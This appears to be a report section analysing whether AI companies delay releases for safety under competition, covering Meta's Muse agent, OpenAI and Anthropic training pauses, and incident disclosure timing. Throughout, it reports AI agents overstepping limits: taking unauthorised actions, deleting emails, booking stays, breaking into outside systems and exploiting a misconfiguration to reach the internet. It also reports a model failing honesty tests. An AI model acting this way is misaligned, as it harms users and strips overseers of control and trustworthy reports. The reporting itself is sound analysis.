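With an owner like this, a company's caution depends on what one or two people believe. Zuckerberg thinks ordinary safeguards will probably be enough, so he is less likely than Hassabis or Amodei to see a reason to stop. If he changed his mind, Meta could become more careful faster than any of its rivals, but he could also change it back. Meta agreed to let the Oversight Board make binding decisions on individual posts, which shows that he can accept some limits, but a post is worth much less to Meta than a frontier model.

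An owner's caution may also end when someone else takes over. The independent directors' proposal would have ended Zuckerberg's extra votes when he died or left, giving other shareholders control. Without it, his voting power could pass to heirs whose views on AI nobody knows. Anthropic's trustees can at least choose successors who share their concern about AI.

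## Decisions to delay or release under competition

Whoever has the power to stop a release is most likely to need it when a rival is already selling a similar product. Giving up revenue to delay a release shows a company's commitment to safety more clearly than any other safety investment. A company can budget for a safety team, but it can't predict how many sales a delay will lose, and customers who leave may never return.

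The positions in this debate predict different behaviour when a rival moves first. If diversified companies care less about safety, one that is behind would release at once, while an AI-first laboratory with cautious business customers would wait longer. If wealth makes companies careful, Meta or Google would wait longer, because they can do without the product. If competition matters more than the core business, both groups would shorten their delays as a rival gets close. Zuckerberg's case for wide access gives the vaguest prediction, because it implies that early release is generally good for safety but that a developer with a comfortable lead can take its time.

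A rival can change whether a company delays or releases a product, even if no one's view of the risk changes. In a hypothetical case, a company can test a product for up to four more months, and each month of testing prevents less harm than the one before.

| Month of testing | Expected losses prevented | Worth it if delay costs $20 million a month | Worth it if delay costs $50 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|
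| First | $60 million | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $40 million | Yes | No |
| Third | $25 million | Yes | No |
| Fourth | $15 million | No | No |

With no rival, the company tests for three months. If a rival appears after the second month and raises the cost of delay to $50 million, the company releases immediately, even though a third month of testing would prevent as much harm as it would have without the rival. The $40 million the company has already given up still counts as safety investment.

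### Muse before its release

Meta's Muse agent followed a similar course. Meta decided to build it after OpenClaw, a free agent released by an Austrian programmer in November 2025, became popular with software developers. The Indian Express reports that Nat Friedman, who runs Meta's AI products, showed Muse to the board in February 2026. Muse ran on Anthropic's models at first. Vishal Shah, Meta's vice president of AI products, said the company already had a version of Muse it could have released when it unveiled its own Muse Spark model in April. Meta released Muse on 8 September, about five months later.

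Meta had good reasons to delay releasing Muse. In February, an agent took over the work computer of Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, and deleted her emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. When Meta's employees tested Muse, it sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy things from fraudulent websites. In another test, it changed a user's password without permission.

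Meta described its safeguards on launch day. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that each user's agent runs in an isolated part of its own cloud computer and never sees the user's real passwords. Everything it does in the outside world passes through a separate program, Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Other models check its requests and answers for dangerous content and for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent will read. Meta also opened its bug bounty to everyone, with rewards of up to $300,000.

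Sheasha writes that most of the effort on Muse went into making it safer to operate. Meta hasn't said how many staff or how much money this took, but a design like this requires a lot of engineering. The five-month wait probably cost Meta money too, even though the app is free. In October The Irish Times noted that Meta's shares had risen almost 10 percent, or roughly $160 billion, since around the time of the launch. Other news also moved the shares, and a delay only postpones such a gain, but the wait was still expensive if investors credited even a small part of the rise to Muse.

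### The August meeting

In August, an agent from Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees, was quickly becoming popular. At a meeting with Friedman and Alexandr Wang, Zuckerberg said that Meta could launch Muse in spite of its risks, The Indian Express reports, citing three people who knew about the discussion. Two of them said that Wang and Friedman knew about the recent safety problems. A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release, and said the company had delayed Muse for months "to make sure we got this right".

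In both accounts, Meta held Muse back for safety, and they differ only on why it ended the delay. The three sources are anonymous and may not have been present for the decision, while the other account comes from a spokesperson whose job was to defend the company. The timing is consistent with the sources' account, but also with Meta having finished the product in August.

Events in the last weeks before the launch make the sources' version somewhat more likely. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta's Muse AI agent before launch*, relaying reporting by 404 Media, describes serious flaws that Meta's engineers found in the isolation around the agent. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach confidential Meta databases. Several teams worked nights and weekends on repairs, and a source at Meta said they had to finish without delaying the launch. If safety alone had decided the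 date, such a late discovery would probably have moved it. But Meta repaired the flaws before launching, and 404 Media notes that a rush like this is common before a major launch.

If the sources are right, the release of Muse weakens the argument that wealth makes companies patient. Meta was worth more than $1.5 trillion and did not need Muse's income, yet it ended its delay in response to a company with 14 employees. Zuckerberg wanted a large network of users early, so waiting risked more than a few months of sales. OpenAI launched its own agent, Dots, three weeks after Muse, so Meta would have launched after OpenAI if it had tested for another month. Competition explains the timing best, because Meta waited for months while no rival threatened it and released Muse soon after one did.

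### Faults since the launch

The first widely reported fault involved a sale on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes how Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising anyone was coming. Meta investigated, but it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones the seller had already given.

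In September an outside researcher found a way into a user's cloud computer, where Muse keeps emails and files. Meta first rated the flaw a high-severity incident, according to The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*, but later lowered the rating and said it had put the flaw in the wrong category. An attack would work only if the user asked Muse to open a malicious page and then clicked "allow" on a security notice, according to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*. Meta made the notice more prominent. The researcher had reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program, so at least one safeguard worked as intended.

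Employees continued to find problems. For *Not a-Muse-d!*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions by Muse. One employee said the agent had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Reuters also worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute to test whether Muse could read Signal messages. Muse could read them on an Android phone and an Apple laptop, using permissions from its initial setup, but could not read them on an iPhone. Isolating the agent in the cloud evidently does little to limit what it can read on a user's own devices.

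Meta called these "isolated incidents" and said the model had made up many of the strange messages, rather than leaking them from other accounts. Reuters couldn't establish whether those messages were made up or leaked. Meta's terms of service make users responsible for what the agent does, which may weaken the legal pressure that Zuckerberg says keeps companies careful.

None of these faults is close to a catastrophe, and a longer delay might not have prevented them. Meta's staff had been using Muse since early 2026 and still missed some of them. But an agent that books a holiday without being asked has a small alignment problem, and more capable agents with the same problem could do much more damage.

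### The missing report on Muse Wonder

Five weeks after Muse, Meta released Muse Wonder, its strongest model. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* describes the results in the model card Meta published with it. Meta could not rule out that the model without safeguards had reached the company's high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse. It rated the remaining risk with safeguards as moderate or lower. Meta said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon", but none appeared to be public on 4 December, more than seven weeks after the launch.

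In April, Meta promised to publish safety and preparedness reports. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* sets out the evidence behind the decision to launch that model. Muse Spark 1.1 came out on 9 July (Fortune, 2026). Its report is more than 100 pages long and includes interviews with the model conducted before its release. Outsiders therefore know less about the safety of Meta's strongest model than about these two weaker ones.

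Meta may have run all the same tests on Muse Wonder without writing them up. The model card covers the main dangers, and since the weights are closed, Meta could still withdraw the model if someone found a serious problem. But outside experts can't question a release decision until they see the evidence for it. Writing up the evidence would have cost little compared with building the model, and Meta could have shown that safety came first by delaying the release until the report was ready.

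### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI-first laboratories held back more work in 2026 than in any earlier year on public record, but often only after something had gone wrong.

| Decision | Date in 2026 | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic declines to release Mythos publicly | April | Concern about its hacking ability |
| Meta delays Muse | April to September | Faults in tests |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model | Before 20 July | Incidents during that use |
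| Anthropic pauses outside hacking tests and higher-risk training | From late July | Incidents during tests |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | July to August | The Hugging Face break-in, and concern about Astra |
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra | August | Concern about its hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | September | A model's unauthorised internet access |
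| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Failed tests |

Anthropic's decision on Mythos is the strongest case of caution before an incident. Gizmodo reports that the company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy around that time. One of the break-ins that Anthropic later disclosed also happened in April, but the company didn't discover it until July. Anthropic may have given up less revenue than it seems, because it had more demand than it could serve in the first half of 2026. It could use some of the computing power that Mythos would have needed to earn money from other models.

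In its first pause of the summer, OpenAI suspended internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the model had taken unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI built new tests from these failures and restored limited use under closer monitoring. Customers weren't using the model, so the pause took up research time but didn't reduce current sales.

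The break-in at Hugging Face led to a larger pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20 percent of what the monitored models themselves used. (This can't be compared with the 6 percent of research computing that Anthropic devoted to safety, because OpenAI's figure covers only the activity it monitors.)

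The pause was partial, as smaller training runs and tests continued (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also restricted work on Astra, its next model, because it couldn't rule out that the model had a critical level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may have been the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity, although Anthropic had already limited the release of Mythos for much the same reason. OpenAI always said it would release Astra eventually, and by October it was selling the model.

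Anthropic's pause came to light two weeks after OpenAI's. The company had stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It had also suspended higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Some of this work was still on hold at the end of August, pending staff review or better monitoring, according to OODA Loop.

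Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, that these pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A popular commentator known as Roon wanted laboratories to act before the next loss of control. This is difficult because a company needs a test to know when to stop, and Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had given no warning of such serious misalignment.

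OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its task, getting permission for actions and communicating with users (UA.News, *OpenAI cancels October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests*).

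OpenAI made this decision while Anthropic and Meta were releasing stronger models, so it counts against the view that close competition always leads to a release. But the failed tests covered things that paying customers care about, since a business wouldn't want an agent that misreports its own work, whatever it thought of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only the extra sales a newer model would have brought.

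In September OpenAI stopped training its strongest models again, because a research model had taken advantage of a configuration mistake to get some access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. By the time training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI had fixed the flaws its own agents found while trying to break out. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

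Nolan suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to compete over which could look more serious about safety, while trying not to lose customers to a more capable model. Both were reportedly preparing to go public at the time. A pause can reassure investors after a string of break-ins, so a better reputation may have partly made up for the delay.

### Earlier cases at Google, Microsoft and Amazon

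The clearest delays at the other large diversified companies are older and involve less capable systems. Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from general release. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers would damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google's caution also protected its search advertising. It still released its own chatbot, Bard, less than four months after ChatGPT. As with Muse, a rich company waited until a smaller rival had succeeded.

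Microsoft postponed the Windows feature Recall in June 2024, days before its planned launch. Recall took regular screenshots so that AI could search them later, and security researchers had shown how easily an attacker could read the stored data. Recall became generally available about ten months late. Customers could still buy the new laptops meant to include it, so Microsoft probably lost few sales.

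Amazon gave up revenue more directly in June 2020, when it barred police from using its face-recognition service, Rekognition, for a year. It later extended the ban indefinitely. IBM had left the face-recognition business two days before Amazon's announcement, and Microsoft said the day after it that it wouldn't sell such software to police until a national law governed the technology. This fits Askell and colleagues' model of cooperation between rivals, but all three companies were also responding to the protests after the police killing of George Floyd.

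### How quickly companies disclosed incidents

Quick disclosure is another sign of what a company will give up for safety, because it can lose customers by admitting that its models reached outside systems during a test. In July, OpenAI disclosed its part in that month's Hugging Face break-in. Fortune (2026) reports that this led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents.

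Anthropic acted quickly once it started its review. It began on 23 July, had found all three incidents by the next day and told those affected on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. It told the public on 30 July. But the earliest incident dated from April, so the organisation involved did not hear from Anthropic for about three months.

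An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government website on 18 June, and the authorities criticised the company for reporting it almost three months later, according to UA.News. It isn't clear when OpenAI found out. In another case, OpenAI learned of an incident on 29 July from Irregular, a company that tests its models. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The number could be that high because its models caused more trouble than other companies' models did, or because OpenAI searched harder.

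Meta disclosed an incident in early August, about a week after Anthropic. A model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system because an outside tester had set up the test wrongly, according to a news article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Without the date of the incident, we can't tell whether Meta was faster or slower to disclose than the two laboratories. The three announcements came within about three weeks of each other, which suggests that one company's disclosure puts pressure on the rest, regardless of their main business. These dates don't show how Google compares, so the main test of any general claim is still missing.

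### Delays the public never hears about

Companies choose which delays to reveal. Zuckerberg brought up the Muse delay a week after the launch, when he was arguing against an industry-wide slowdown. According to The Irish Times, he has also said that Meta slowed its internal AI work at times to make sure its products were safe, but outsiders can't check this without dates or model names. Anthropic and OpenAI have more reason than Meta to publicise a pause, just as they have more reason to publish safety research. A count of known delays therefore probably overstates how careful the AI-first laboratories are compared with diversified companies.

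The public also doesn't learn that a release was rushed unless someone discloses it. The August meeting is known only because three people described it to reporters. Similar meetings may have taken place at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and gone unreported.

A few cases can still disprove a sweeping claim. Meta held Muse back for about five months, so companies funded by advertising do sometimes give up time for safety. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so AI-first laboratories don't always put the next sale first. Ranking the two groups takes far more evidence. Suppose one view is that diversified companies rush 80 percent of their releases when a rival threatens, and another is that every AI developer rushes half. A single rushed release by Meta is only 1.6 times as likely under the first view. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now give the first a 62 percent chance,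 and less if the anonymous account of the August meeting might be wrong.
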